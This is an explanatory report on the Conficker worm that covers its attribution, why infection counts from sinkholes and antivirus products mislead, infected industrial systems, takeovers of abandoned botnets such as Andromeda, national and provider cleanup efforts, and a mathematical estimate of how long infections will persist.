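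Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced in June 2011 that it had helped to break up a scareware ring that used Conficker. IT World Canada reports that the operation included 19 raids in Ukraine and interviews with 16 people. The ring had taken $72 million from about 960,000 victims, and CRN's *FBI Busts International Scareware Rings* says it had operated for three years. Conficker probably accounted for only part of this fraud, since version E was active so briefly. An FBI spokeswoman would say only that there were "indications" that a Conficker variant was one of the ways the ring had delivered its scareware. KrebsOnSecurity noticed that the SBU's photograph of the seized computers was identical to one published the previous autumn about a different case.

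American courts later sentenced two men who had processed card payments for the ring. The first was Mikael Patrick Sallnert, a Swede (U.S. Department of Justice, *Payment Processor For Scareware Cybercrime Ring Sentenced To 48 Months In Prison*, 2012). The second was Alexander Mihailovski of Belarus, who received four years (U.S. Department of Justice, *Belarus Native Involved in Credit Card Processing ‘Scareware’ Scheme Sentenced*, 2017).

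The people who wrote the worm may never have been among the suspects. An LAist piece based on an interview with Mark Bowden describes the group arrested in Ukraine as leasing part of the botnet, which would make them customers of the operators. Bowden told PBS, in *Book chronicles fight to save web from sophisticated computer worm*, that the public still didn't know who the creators were, though he thought the FBI might.

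Some evidence points to Ukraine. Version A shut itself down on any computer with a Ukrainian keyboard layout, a precaution criminals sometimes take to avoid trouble with their local police. Porras and colleagues found a more specific clue in their logs. On 27 December 2008, two days before the first sighting of version B, one computer in Kiev and another in Buenos Aires contacted an address from version A's list using version B's form of request. Ordinary infected computers could not have done this, because version A could not produce such a request and version B did not contact any addresses until January. The researchers thought the worm's authors might have been testing their new version.

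In a later account summarised by Bekker, Bowden wrote that most experts had come to believe that Ukrainian criminals built Conficker as a platform for theft, although some still disagreed. The account relies on a 2015 article in a journal that circulated only among people with security clearances. However, *What we've learned from 10 years of the Conficker mystery*, published by former Working Group member F-Secure, concludes that nobody had ever truly solved the mystery.

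## How many machines stayed infected, and what they could still do

Nobody could directly count the machines running Conficker. The Working Group's sinkholes logged the internet addresses that contacted them, and antivirus companies logged the copies and attacks their products caught. Journalists and some researchers reported both counts as numbers of infected computers, so figures for the same month can differ more than tenfold.

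### Why an address is not a machine

Internet providers assign each customer an address, but some change it more often than others. Asghari and colleagues report that a Dutch subscriber could keep the same address for months, while a German subscriber's usually changed every 24 hours. Suppose each country had 1,000 infected computers, all online every day. After one day, the sinkhole logs would contain about 1,000 addresses from each country. After a week, they would contain about 7,000 from Germany and only slightly more than 1,000 from the Netherlands, so Germany would seem to have almost seven times as many infections.

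The real logs had the same pattern. When Asghari and colleagues counted addresses from February 2011 over periods of three hours to a week, the German total rose much more steeply than the Dutch one. New addresses kept appearing even on the seventh day, by which time most of the infected machines had probably contacted a sinkhole. Since the daily count was stable, most of the new addresses came from old infections.

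Address totals over longer periods are a very poor measure of the number of machines. The sinkholes logged 223 million addresses in 2009 and 120 million in 2013. In six weeks at the end of 2014, they logged 12 million, while Asghari and colleagues estimated that nearly a million machines were infected that year. That is about 12 addresses per machine, or a new one every three and a half days.

Shared addresses cause the opposite error. A router usually gives all the computers in a home or office a single public address, so fifty infected PCs can look like one. Some providers also put many customers behind the same address. Asghari and colleagues left India out of their analysis because they found this practice so widespread there and had no clear way to correct for it. DomainTools' *Conficker and a Brief Tutorial on Working With SIE Channel 80 Sinkhole* (2015), a guide to the sinkhole data,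 mentions a few addresses that contacted the sinkholes unusually often. They probably belonged to proxy servers, which pass on requests from all the computers in a large network.

The two errors don't reliably cancel out, because both vary from country to country and the first also grows with the length of the count. Asghari and colleagues therefore used the average number of addresses per hour. Few machines change their address within an hour, so this removes most of the overcounting, but it misses every computer switched off at the time. The average therefore captures an unknown fraction of the botnet, which is good enough for comparing how fast infections declined in different countries but not for counting machines.

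Shin, Gu and colleagues (2011), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Conficker*, analyzed eight days of sinkhole data from January 2010, which contained 24,912,492 addresses. They acknowledge both errors but still write of "almost 25 million Conficker victims". Their finding of 40,278 infected addresses in a single block of about 65,000, which belonged to a Vietnamese telecom company, suggests that this is far too high. I doubt that three in five of the connections in that block had the worm. A much smaller number of machines changing addresses would look the same in the logs.

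A count of addresses can be mistaken for a count of machines when other people repeat it. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) states that Conficker had infected 25 million machines by October 2011, but this may well be the same count of addresses.

### The sinkhole counts from 2009 to 2016

Most of the figures in the press came from the Working Group. *Conficker Infection Analysis Turns Spotlight on Number of Compromises* (Prince, 2009) compared the group's count for April 2009 with one by the security company Kaspersky. Internet News' *Researchers* reported the count for July 2009. A member of the group gave a later count in SecurityWeek's *Two Years After the Conficker Worm, Are We Still At Risk?*, and one of the last counts appears in *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* (Cluley). The table combines these counts with the researchers'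 own.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January 2009 | 4.7 million (A), 6.7 million (B) | All addresses seen up to then | Porras and colleagues |
| Early February 2009 | Under 1 million (A), under 3 million (B) | Addresses active at the time | Porras and colleagues |
| April 2009 | 200,652 | Addresses in the peer-to-peer network in 24 hours | Prince |
| April 2009 | 3.6 million | Addresses with A, B or C | Prince |
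| 24 July 2009 | Over 5.5 million | Active addresses | Internet News |
| 28 October 2009 | Over 7 million | Addresses with A, B or C | Prince |
| 1–8 January 2010 | 24.9 million | All addresses seen in eight days | Shin and colleagues |
| Early 2011 | At least 4 million | Addresses per day, read as about 2 million PCs | SecurityWeek |
| 2014 | Nearly 1 million | Machines, estimated from sinkhole logs | Asghari and colleagues |
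| October 2015 | Over 700,000 | Addresses routinely seen | DomainTools |
| Around the start of 2016 | Over 600,000 | Addresses | Cluley |

The first two rows come from the same researchers, only a week or two apart. They had seen 11.4 million addresses in total, but fewer than 4 million were active. Porras and colleagues thought press figures at the time, which went up to about nine million, were probably too high.

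Kaspersky's figure of 200,652 covers only machines with version C, because only those could join the peer-to-peer network. The figure led some people to ask whether the outbreak had been exaggerated, but most of the botnet was still running A or B, and a Kaspersky researcher told Prince that the total was still in the millions. Kaspersky's figure is also far below the Working Group's count of nearly one million machines that had received C. Kaspersky's program may have missed many of these because it had to find them by taking part in the network's traffic, and it did so for only one day.

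The Working Group's count almost doubled between April and October 2009, after the operators had abandoned the botnet. All three figures for that period are counts of IP addresses seen at the group's own sinkholes. The growth is therefore more trustworthy than any one total, unless the group was capturing more of the traffic by October.

The decline after that is harder to date. According to the press figures, the count had fallen from seven million to about four million by early 2011, but Asghari and colleagues found that infections in a typical country peaked only in the last weeks of 2010. China may explain part of the difference, because its count fell sharply near the end of that year. They found hints that the cause was a sudden adoption of IPv6, a newer kind of internet address that the sinkholes could not detect directly. If so, some of the decline came from infected machines going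 undetected.

The conversions from addresses to machines are also rough. SecurityWeek halved its number of addresses without explaining why. DomainTools counted its 700,000 addresses as 700,000 computers, which would be 350,000 at SecurityWeek's ratio. There could also have been more infected machines than addresses in 2015, if companies with many infections behind one address had come to make up a larger share of the remaining infections.

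DomainTools also reported that traffic to the sinkholes had mostly levelled off. But DomainTools measured the volume of requests, which a few busy proxies could keep high for a while even as the number of infected machines fell. The safest reading of the series is that several million machines were infected at the peak and several hundred thousand still were seven years after the worm appeared.

### What antivirus detections measure

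Later figures mostly come from antivirus companies, whose products record a detection whenever they find the worm, even if they block it before it runs. One infected laptop can therefore cause thousands of detections by attacking the protected computers around it, while a factory with a hundred infected machines and no antivirus software causes none. Cluley points out that nearly every antivirus program could recognise Conficker by then, so the computers still spreading it were those without antivirus software.

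Trend Micro's *Examining CONFICKER/DOWNAD's Impact on Legacy Systems* gives the longest series of detection counts. The company's products detected the worm 2,564,618 times in 2012, about 1.8 million times in 2013, and more than 20,000 times every month in 2016 and 2017. The figures for 2014 and 2015 are below 300,000 a year but appear to cover only business customers, so some of the apparent drop after 2013 may come from a change in what the company counted.

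CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* reported Trend Micro's 2012 figure as the 2017 figure and described it as "successful infections". Dark Reading's *Conficker: The Worm That Won't Die*, covering the same research, reported that Trend Micro had detected and blocked the worm about 330,000 times in 2017, roughly an eighth of the 2012 figure. CyberScoop also attributed 41% of the total, or more than a million infections, to health care, but Trend Micro's 41% covered government, manufacturing and health care together.

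Rankings are no better a measure of how many machines had the worm. Around the start of 2016, the security company Check Point reported that Conficker accounted for about one in five malware detections among its British business customers. A worm that repeatedly attacks every computer it can find will rank above a program that criminals email to a few chosen victims, even if the second program infects more machines. eWeek's *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* adds that security companies' statistics often disagree because the companies have different customers.

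### The missing figure for 2026

There appears to be no public worldwide count of Conficker infections for 2025 or 2026, and Carhart and Hoff do not give one in their July 2026 paper. The most recent number they cite is from 2020, when Trend Micro found the worm on hundreds of industrial computers. IBM's security researchers also saw it on industrial networks in 2021.

The data for a new count may exist. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that collects sinkhole data, lists infections by type in its reports, according to Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre. National response teams use such data to find infected machines in their own countries.

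But a sinkhole count would miss many of the machines that concern Carhart and Hoff, because industrial networks often block outgoing traffic. The count could fall to zero while the worm was still spreading inside factories. Carhart (2026), in *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026*, writes that industrial companies are often installing network monitoring for the first time in years, and that it is not unusual for them to find 10 to 70 different worms. Nobody knows how many infected machines these networks contain. As people replace the ordinary PCs that appear in the sinkhole logs, the uncounted machines become a larger share of those still infected.

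### What the infected machines still did

The infected machines needed no operator to keep attacking other computers on their network. This could disrupt an office even if every other computer was fully patched. Many organisations lock an account after a few wrong passwords to prevent guessing. Version B's password guessing could use up the permitted attempts almost at once and lock out the account's owner. An administrator could unlock the account, but the worm would lock it again until somebody found the machine doing the guessing.

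Carhart and Hoff report that worms without an operator still take up memory and network capacity on old industrial equipment, and that this becomes more serious as the hardware ages. Dragos has responded to several cases in which old malware made Windows computers unstable, caused more important systems to fail and disrupted the plant's operations. Carhart and Hoff do not name the plants or say how many of the cases involved Conficker. Dragos' chief executive, Robert Lee, claims in the same paper that Conficker has done more damage to industrial companies than China, Russia and Iran combined. He gives no figures, and his company sells protection against such damage.

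The best-documented late case is the Gundremmingen nuclear power plant in Germany. According to Idaho National Laboratory, a routine security check found Conficker there on 24 April 2016, seven and a half years after Microsoft's patch. The worm was on 18 systems in the network that oversees fuel handling, including a computer with software for displaying data from the equipment that moves the fuel rods. Officials suspected that someone had accidentally brought it in on a USB stick. The network had no connection to the internet, so the worm could not connect to outside computers or spread beyond the plant.

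Staff shut the plant down for two days while they wiped the infected systems and checked the others. The laboratory reports no effect on the fuel machinery, so the downtime came from the precautions. The laboratory based its account on public reports and filled the gaps with an hour-by-hour timeline of a generic infection. In that timeline, the worm installs Waledac and fake antivirus software, which a machine without internet access could hardly have downloaded in 2016. The date and basic facts are therefore more reliable than the sequence of events.

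The later industrial reports do not describe single incidents in this detail, but they indicate how the worm was spreading. Trend Micro's 2020 data, as summarised by Carhart and Hoff, include variants that spread by guessing administrator passwords, even to newer versions of Windows. The worm was therefore still active, and not only present as old files detected by scanners.

An operator could have done much more with the same machines. Shin and colleagues estimated that in early 2010 the botnet could have generated nearly two terabits of traffic per second, even if defenders blocked some of the blacklisted addresses. That much traffic could overwhelm websites or parts of the internet. The estimate relies on counts of addresses, many of which belonged to the same machines, so the true capacity was probably several times lower, though still dangerous.

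### How someone can take over an abandoned botnet

Such a takeover happened in 2022 with Andromeda, a family of malware that spreads on USB drives. Dark Reading's *Russia-Linked Turla APT Sneakily Co-Opts Ancient Andromeda USB Infections* describes it as an off-the-shelf commercial program dating back to at least 2013. Infected machines contacted a list of domain names for instructions. The criminals who once used Andromeda had stopped, and some of their domain registrations had expired.

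The security company Mandiant found that another group had re-registered at least three of these names. Mandiant suspected Turla, a hacking group that researchers link to Russia. MITRE's *C0026* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking campaigns, describes the methods only as consistent with Turla's earlier operations.

According to SecurityBrief UK, the group began registering the names in January 2022. Machines still infected with Andromeda then contacted the group's servers and apparently sent basic information about themselves, including their internet addresses. The group used this information to choose its victims. In September, it sent some of them a program called Kopiluwak to explore the network, followed by QuietCanary, which Computer Weekly says stole documents and other files.

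Mandiant was still seeing Andromeda in many industries but found the new programs only in Ukraine. It suspected the group was counting on defenders to overlook such an old infection among their other alerts.

The accounts disagree about how the machines got infected. Computer Weekly writes that Turla spread the USB drives itself. SecurityWeek quotes Mandiant describing Andromeda as still spreading from infected drives and warning that new attackers can take control through the old domain names. MITRE also refers to previous Andromeda victims. If Mandiant and MITRE are right, Turla got access by buying a few domain names and waiting for infected machines to make contact, without having to break into these organisations.

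Conficker is harder to take over this way because it runs only programs signed by its operators. Whatever check Andromeda made did not stop the group that took it over.

Three kinds of attackers could still have benefited from an open Conficker name:

- **The original operators,** or anyone who bought or stole their private key, could have sent the machines new programs straight away.
- **Someone able to break the key** could have done the same. Cryptographers no longer consider keys as short as version A's safe, but version B's was much longer.
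- **Anyone else** could have collected a list of infected addresses, along with the number of other machines that each had infected. That would not have given them control, but the Andromeda attackers also started by collecting information about their victims. Conficker had switched off automatic updates on these computers, so many would have had other weaknesses to exploit.

### Whether Conficker stayed contained

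Conficker stayed contained only in the sense that nobody seems to have used the botnet again. No public account describes new commands to the infected machines after version E appeared in April 2009.

For versions A and B, this depended first on the domain names. Carhart and Hoff write that Conficker's domains have mostly expired or been seized. Expiry alone would protect nobody, because anyone can register an expired name and the worm will keep producing new ones for as long as any copy runs. The registries therefore have to keep blocking the names. They can calculate the lists years ahead, so this takes little work once they have agreed to it. But if a single registry stopped, some of the names would be open to registration every day, and it is unclear whether all the registries still block them in 2026.

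Holding the domain names matters more for containment than running the sinkhole servers. Asghari and colleagues found gaps in the logs, usually of a few hours but once of several weeks, when the servers were not working. The gaps interrupted the counting and the reports that network owners needed for cleanup, but they did not in themselves let the worm's operators regain control, because the defenders still held the names. Running the servers was not technically demanding by 2015, when DomainTools put the traffic at about seven megabits per second, which an ordinary home connection could carry, but somebody still had to maintain them and pass the results on.

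Version C's peer-to-peer channel stayed open, so containment depended on the operators losing interest and the infected machines gradually disappearing. A SecurityWeek article assessed C as dead or dying quickly by 2011, and an attempt to seize the rest of the botnet as unlikely but not impossible.

As the number of infected machines falls, a takeover becomes less attractive to anyone who wants a large botnet, and it becomes harder to persuade people to keep blocking the names. But the Andromeda attackers were interested in only a few organisations in one country and ignored the other infected machines. The registries would therefore have a reason to keep blocking Conficker's names even if only a few thousand machines could still reach them.

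## Why infected machines were not cleaned

Microsoft had published a patch and a free removal tool by early 2009, but Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million infected machines in 2014. Their study, at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, was the first long-term measurement of how a botnet's machines get cleaned. They examined whether national cleanup campaigns had sped up the process.

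### What an abandoned botnet can show about cleanup

It is hard to know why an ordinary botnet shrinks, because owners may have cleaned their machines, or the operators may have stopped infecting new ones or moved the old ones to a different program. By the spring of 2009, Conficker's operators were gone and the main technical countermeasures were in place, so most later changes in the number of infections came from owners, internet providers and automatic software. The sinkhole logs were also unusually complete and contained almost only Conficker traffic.

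The logs ran from February 2009 to September 2014. The Delft researchers studied 62 countries, comprising the 34 mostly rich members of the OECD, seven other members of the European Union, and 21 others with many infections. They left out India and Malaysia, which also had many infections, because of measurement problems. For each country, they divided the average hourly count of infected addresses by the number of broadband subscribers. To keep gaps in the logs from distorting the results, they discarded the 10% of weekly figures that differed most from those of the surrounding two months.

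The logs do not distinguish cleanup from new infection. Conficker was still spreading, so a country where people cleaned a thousand machines while the worm infected another thousand would look the same as one with no cleanups and no new infections. The researchers' "cleanup rate" is therefore the rate of net decline, and it also counts machines that people threw away.

### The model and why it is not an epidemic model

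In most countries the number of infections rose quickly, levelled off and then slowly fell. Asghari and colleagues described this with two formulas that meet at the peak.

Before the peak: bots(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

From the peak onwards: bots(*t*) = *H* × e^(−*γ*(*t* − *t*ₚ))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| bots(*t*) | Infection level at time *t*, in weeks |
| *K* | Ceiling that the growth would approach if it continued |
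| *r* | Growth rate |
| *t*₀ | Midpoint of the growth, when infections reach half of *K* |
| *t*ₚ | Time of the peak |
| *H* | Height of the peak, which is the value of the first formula at *t*ₚ |
| *γ* | Decay rate, the proportion by which infections shrink each week |

The first formula is logistic growth. Early on, every infected machine helps infect others, so the population grows in proportion to its size. Growth slows as the worm runs out of vulnerable machines. The second formula is exponential decay, in which the population shrinks by the same percentage every week.

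Researchers often model worms with equations from epidemiology. The basic version, the SIR model, divides machines into susceptible, infected and recovered groups and sets a rate for each transition between them. It fitted the Conficker data reasonably well, but it leaves out reinfection, which was a serious problem in companies. It also treats the rates as constant, which is hard to believe over six years.

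More elaborate epidemic models relax these assumptions by adding quantities that nobody can observe. Very different combinations of values can then fit the same curve equally well, and for some countries this happened even with the basic model. This matters little for forecasting an outbreak, but the Delft researchers wanted to compare values between countries, so they needed values that the data could determine. Their curves fitted closely, with an R-squared (the share of variation that a model accounts for) of at least 0.95 in every country.

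The simpler model includes no mechanism for the decline, so *γ* shows how quickly infections disappeared but not why.

### How fast the infected population shrank

The median decay rate was 0.009 a week. At that rate, an infected population shrinks by about 0.9% a week and 37% a year, since e^(−0.009 × 52), or 63%, of the machines remain after 52 weeks. In the slowest countries the rate was around 0.005, a fall of 23% a year, while in the fastest the population more than halved in a year.

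Countries differed much more in how badly the worm hit them. At the peak, the hourly count ranged from 0.01% of broadband subscribers to more than 1%. A badly hit country could still clean up quickly. Belarus had a peak well above the median and the fastest decline of all.

The declines were also smooth. A campaign that cleaned many machines at once would have caused a sudden drop, and the researchers report only one, in China, which IPv6 may explain.

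### The national cleanup centres

Several countries had set up national anti-botnet centres by 2011. A centre typically collected the addresses of infected machines and passed them to internet providers, which could identify the customer using each address. The German centre, Botfrei, opened in 2010 with some government funding and also offered free removal tools and a telephone helpline.

Asghari and colleagues list six countries with such programmes (Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands) and add Finland in one comparison. If the programmes worked, infections in these countries should have grown more slowly, peaked lower and, above all, declined faster. The researchers found no clear sign of any of these effects. They compared decay rates in countries with and without programmes using a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the countries and checks whether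 one group tends to rank higher. The result was *p* = 0.54, so if the programmes had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time.

The centres may still have had an effect. With only six or seven countries in one group, the test could easily miss a modest improvement. Governments also chose whether to set up a centre, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. And much of Germany's response to Conficker took place before its centre opened, according to staff at the centre's parent organisation.

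The centres worked mainly with consumer internet providers, and this was the right focus, because such providers had between 64% and 89% of the infected addresses in these countries in 2010. At least in Germany and the Netherlands, the centres also covered Conficker, since participants said they had passed on the sinkhole data. This left the researchers with the possibility that providers received the data and did little with it.

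The Delft researchers still count this as a failure of the centres, which were meant to get providers to act. That is a fair judgement of the centres, but if few customers were ever contacted about Conficker, the null result is weak evidence of what contacting most of them would have achieved.

In the Netherlands, consumer providers' share of Conficker infections fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013, so infected machines were disappearing faster from their networks than from others in the country. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up for the Dutch government, found the same pattern across several botnets. Networks that belonged to AbuseHUB, the Dutch centre, improved faster than those that did not. However, the improvement had started before AbuseHUB was fully running, and the researchers judged the evidence of its effect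 inconclusive.

They also compared six countries with long-running programmes and five similar countries without one, among them Britain and Norway. They write that the countries with programmes did better on every botnet except GameOver Zeus, but in their own figures for Conficker, the countries without programmes did slightly better. In a ranking where 60 is the cleanest, the countries with programmes averaged 43 in 2015 and those without averaged 46. Between 2014 and 2015, the number of infected addresses seen per day fell by 47% in Britain and by 40% in Germany.

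### What did predict a bad outbreak

Countries where more people used Windows XP and Vista, which had the original flaw, naturally had more infections. The correlation was 0.55. Asghari and colleagues divided each country's peak by its share of XP and Vista users to get infections per vulnerable user, and then looked for what explained the remaining differences:

log(peak per XP/Vista user) = *α* + *β*₁ × ICT development + *β*₂ × unlicensed software + *ε*

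Here *α* is a constant, *β*₁ and *β*₂ are the strengths of the two effects, and *ε* is whatever they leave unexplained. ICT development is a United Nations index of a country's digital infrastructure, use and skills. The software figures are estimates from the Business Software Alliance, an industry group.

Among countries with similar rates of unlicensed software use, those with low ICT development (one standard deviation below the mean) had 2.2 times as many infections per vulnerable user as those with high development (one standard deviation above). Unlicensed software made a larger difference. Countries where its use was high, by the same measure, had 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user as countries where it was low, with ICT development held equal. Together the two factors accounted for 78% of the variation in infection rates between countries.

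The link with unlicensed software is plausible because people with an unlicensed copy of Windows often switch off automatic updates. They worry that Microsoft will disable their copy, although Microsoft has said repeatedly that unlicensed copies still get security updates. But the link is a correlation between countries, so it does not show that the people with unlicensed copies were the ones with the worm. Poverty could contribute to both unlicensed use and infection.

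The 78% also applies only to the height of the peak. The researchers conclude that these factors influenced both the spread and the cleanup of Conficker, but their regression does not test cleanup. For the decay rate, they report only a weak correlation of 0.26 with how quickly people stopped using XP and Vista. Why infections declined twice as fast in some countries as in others remains largely unexplained.

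In many countries, Conficker shrank more slowly than the market share of XP and Vista between January 2011 and June 2013. If infected computers had been typical of old computers, replacement alone would have reduced infections faster than that. The worm seems to have survived disproportionately among people and organisations that seldom replaced their computers. Part of the gap may be an artefact, though, because an old system's market share falls whenever people buy additional computers, even if they keep using the old ones.

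### Why owners left the worm in place

Most owners probably never knew their machines were infected. Conficker hid itself well, and after April 2009 no operator used it for anything a household would notice. This explanation is an inference, since nobody seems to have surveyed the owners of machines still infected years later. The Delft researchers suggested such a survey as future work.

Notifying customers did not always get their computers cleaned for good. Two North American internet providers that notified customers about Conficker under their own policies told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated notices and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm. CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*, a news article based on an interview with Asghari, describes a customer whose provider made contact 36 times. The customer reported cleaning the computer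 each time, but the infection kept coming back. The article does not give a cause, though an infected USB stick or a second infected computer in the house would explain it.

The instructions could also fail. For licensing reasons, the two providers could not distribute a removal tool themselves, so they had to send customers to other websites, such as microsoft.com, which Conficker blocked on infected computers.

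Other machines may have had no one looking after them. Asghari told CIO that many were probably running Windows XP without automatic updates, and that some could be abandoned embedded systems (computers built into other equipment). He thought the people still infected "might remain infected forever". He was guessing about the types of machine, which the sinkhole logs do not record.

### Why internet providers did little

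An internet provider can identify customers with infected machines, but it gains little by acting. It pays for the support calls, while most of the benefit goes to people on other networks whom the machines might have attacked. *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (Hofmeyr, Moore and colleagues, 2012) cites a survey in which Dutch providers claimed to notify every customer they knew to be infected, but they notified or quarantined only about 10% of infected customers. Providers also feared that customers would switch to a competitor rather than fix the problem, which was one reason the Dutch companies agreed to act together.

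Van Eeten and colleagues describe further obstacles. A provider that tells customers to run a particular tool may be liable if the tool damages their computers, so the advice tends to be vague and hard to follow. Some providers waited until two independent sources had reported a machine before contacting its owner. An infected machine typically had less than a 1% chance of appearing in two sources, so this rule would have excluded almost all infected machines.

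The national centres worked on far too small a scale to make up for this. Data from Microsoft's removal tool suggested that about 1% of Windows computers had some kind of malware at any given time. In Germany and Spain, that would be roughly a hundred infected computers for every notice the centres had sent.

Providers had even less reason to act on Conficker than on other malware, because a botnet without an operator sends no spam and generates few complaints. Asghari and colleagues think that ignoring it was a mistake, because a machine with Conficker was likely to be open to other infections. To check this, they compared the Conficker logs with those of GameOver Zeus, a botnet that criminals used to steal passwords. The GameOver Zeus sinkhole logged about 1.9 million addresses over six weeks at the end of 2014, and 284,000 of them (15%) also appeared in the Conficker logs.

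That figure may be too high, because two computers behind one router count as a match even if each has only one of the infections. Matching the addresses day by day gave 6%. Even this is much more than one would expect by chance, since each program had infected only a small percentage of broadband subscribers. But of the 12 million addresses in the Conficker logs over the same six weeks, only about one in 42 also appeared in the GameOver Zeus logs. Few providers would have paid for a cleanup because of this overlap alone.

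### Where cleanup went better

Finland is the main counterexample. Its national computer emergency team, its telecommunications regulator and its main internet providers had been notifying owners of infected machines since 2005, well before Conficker. According to van Eeten and colleagues, it had the fewest Conficker infections per subscriber of all 62 countries in every year from 2011 to 2015:

| Country | Conficker addresses per day per million subscribers, 2014 |
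|---|---|
| Finland | 23 |
| Netherlands | 88 |
| Germany | 397 |
| Spain | 1,930 |
| Italy | 2,265 |

The sinkholes logged an average of 39 addresses a day from all of Finland in 2014 and 15 in 2015. The worm had been very nearly eliminated there, at least among machines that could reach the sinkholes.

It is less clear how much of this Finland owed to its programme. Asghari told CIO that Norway and Sweden had kept Conficker under control without one. All three are rich countries with good digital infrastructure, and the regression predicts low peaks for such countries. Finland's lead over every other country still suggests that its long effort helped.

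The two North American providers also had relatively few infections at the peak, despite their difficulties with individual customers. The Delft researchers take this as a sign that the notices worked. This evidence is thin, because the companies had volunteered their experience after hearing about the study, and providers that notify customers may well do other things better too.

The researchers are more hopeful about automatic updates, which do not depend on the owner's attention or the provider's budget. They recommend that security updates install by default on every machine, including those with unlicensed software. This would mainly have prevented new infections, because Conficker turned off updates on machines it had already infected.

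### Later experiments with quarantine

Some providers have since gone further than sending notices and put infected customers in quarantine (a "walled garden"), where they can reach only a few websites until they deal with the problem. *Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018) followed 1,208 home customers whom a European provider quarantined between April and October 2017. Forty-four had Conficker, which made it the fourth most common infection among them more than eight years after the outbreak.

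Across all types of malware, 69% of customers removed the infection during their first quarantine and kept it off for the rest of the study. Another 4% removed it, but it reappeared more than a month later. The study had no control group, so some of these people might have cleaned their machines without being quarantined. It does show that a provider can act on Conficker long after its operators have gone, and why many providers are reluctant to do so. About 27% of customers asked for extra help and 10% complained, including shopkeepers whose payment terminals had stopped working. Another 3% threatened to cancel their contracts.

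A randomised trial gives better evidence of what quarantine adds. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, studied customers whose cameras, routers or other connected devices had Mirai, a worm that spreads between such devices. They assigned each customer at random to quarantine, an email or no notice, and checked for the infection over the next 14 days:

| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
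|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

The emails made no measurable difference. When the researchers later telephoned some of the customers, only half of those in the email group remembered receiving an email.

The high cleanup rates for Mirai do not apply to Conficker, which starts again whenever Windows does. Mirai normally stays only in a device's memory, so restarting the device removes it. This probably explains why three quarters of the customers got rid of it without being notified. Only 5% of an earlier group of 97 quarantined customers were infected with Mirai again in the following five months, although most of the vulnerable devices that the researchers tested in their laboratory were reinfected within an hour. The researchers could not explain the difference.

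Quarantine also worked for customers running servers that were not infected but that attackers could misuse. *Tell me you fixed it* covers 1,688 such customers of a medium-sized provider, and 87% of those quarantined fixed the problem. Notices to owners of infected storage devices have a more mixed record. *Am I Infected?* (2025), a study of a service that checks home networks, cites research in which owners removed persistent malware called QSnatch at about the time they were notified. It also cites a survey of 17 people with infected devices, only four of whom completed every recommended step.

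These experiments suggest that the failure to clean up Conficker was less inevitable than it appears from the Delft study alone. The national centres relied heavily on notices, which people often ignore, and providers sent too few of them. A determined quarantine effort could probably have removed many more home infections, but nobody tried one against Conficker on a national scale, and the cost is a serious obstacle. The provider in the 2017 study also exempted its business customers from quarantine, although the worm was hardest to remove from companies.

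Even among the 1,208 home customers the internet provider quarantined, 89 were still infected after a month. Three customers went into quarantine seven times each in six months.

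## How long a worm population takes to die out

When the Delft researchers' logs ended in September 2014, nearly a million machines still had Conficker, and in a typical country the number was falling by about 0.9% a week. At that rate, the worm would take decades to disappear.

### The wait for the last machine

At a decay rate of 0.009 a week, an infected population halves every 77 weeks (ln 2 / 0.009). A population of a million machines has to halve about 20 times before only one is left.

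The expected wait for the last machine follows from a short sum. Suppose that owners clean *N* machines independently of one another, each at the same rate *γ* per week. While *k* machines remain, the next cleanup takes 1/(*kγ*) weeks on average. Adding up these waits from *k* = *N* down to *k* = 1 gives

*T* = (1/*γ*) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*) ≈ (ln *N* + 0.577) / *γ*

The 0.577 is Euler's constant, the gap between this sum and the natural logarithm when *N* is large.

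| Infected machines at the start | Decay rate per week | Expected wait for the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.009 (median country) | 1,600 weeks, or 31 years |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | 1,340 weeks, or 26 years |
| 1,000,000 | 0.018 (double the median) | 800 weeks, or 15 years |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 (slowest countries) | 2,880 weeks, or 55 years |

Counting from 2014, Conficker would die out around 2045 at the median rate and around 2069 at the slowest.

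The size of the population has little effect on how long it takes to die out. Cleaning 900,000 of the million machines overnight would bring the end forward by only about 5 years, while doubling the cleanup rate would halve the total time. At the median rate, 99% of the machines are gone after 10 years, but the remaining 10,000 take another 21, including two years for the last machine.

Even if the rate is exactly right, the date of the last cleanup depends partly on chance. In nine cases out of ten, it would come between 27 and 36 years after the start.

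The same formula gives about 3,600 infected machines at the end of 2026 at the median rate, or 44,000 at the slowest. No public count is available to compare with either figure.

### Why the estimate could be wrong

The formula treats all infected machines as equally likely to be cleaned, but the infections that are easiest to remove disappear first. Even if only 100,000 of the million machines were in countries with the slowest cleanup rate, those infections would take about 46 years to disappear, however quickly other countries removed theirs.

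There may also be slow groups that nobody could detect from the logs. Suppose that 1% of the machines, perhaps on neglected factory networks, disappeared at a rate of only 0.002 a week. Over the roughly 195 weeks between the typical peak and the end of the logs, the total would have stayed within 3% of the curve for a uniform population, a difference too small to see in sinkhole data. Yet the 10,000 slow machines would take about 94 years to die out. Asghari and colleagues found that infections fell along nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, which is good evidence about most of the population but little evidence about the last 1%.

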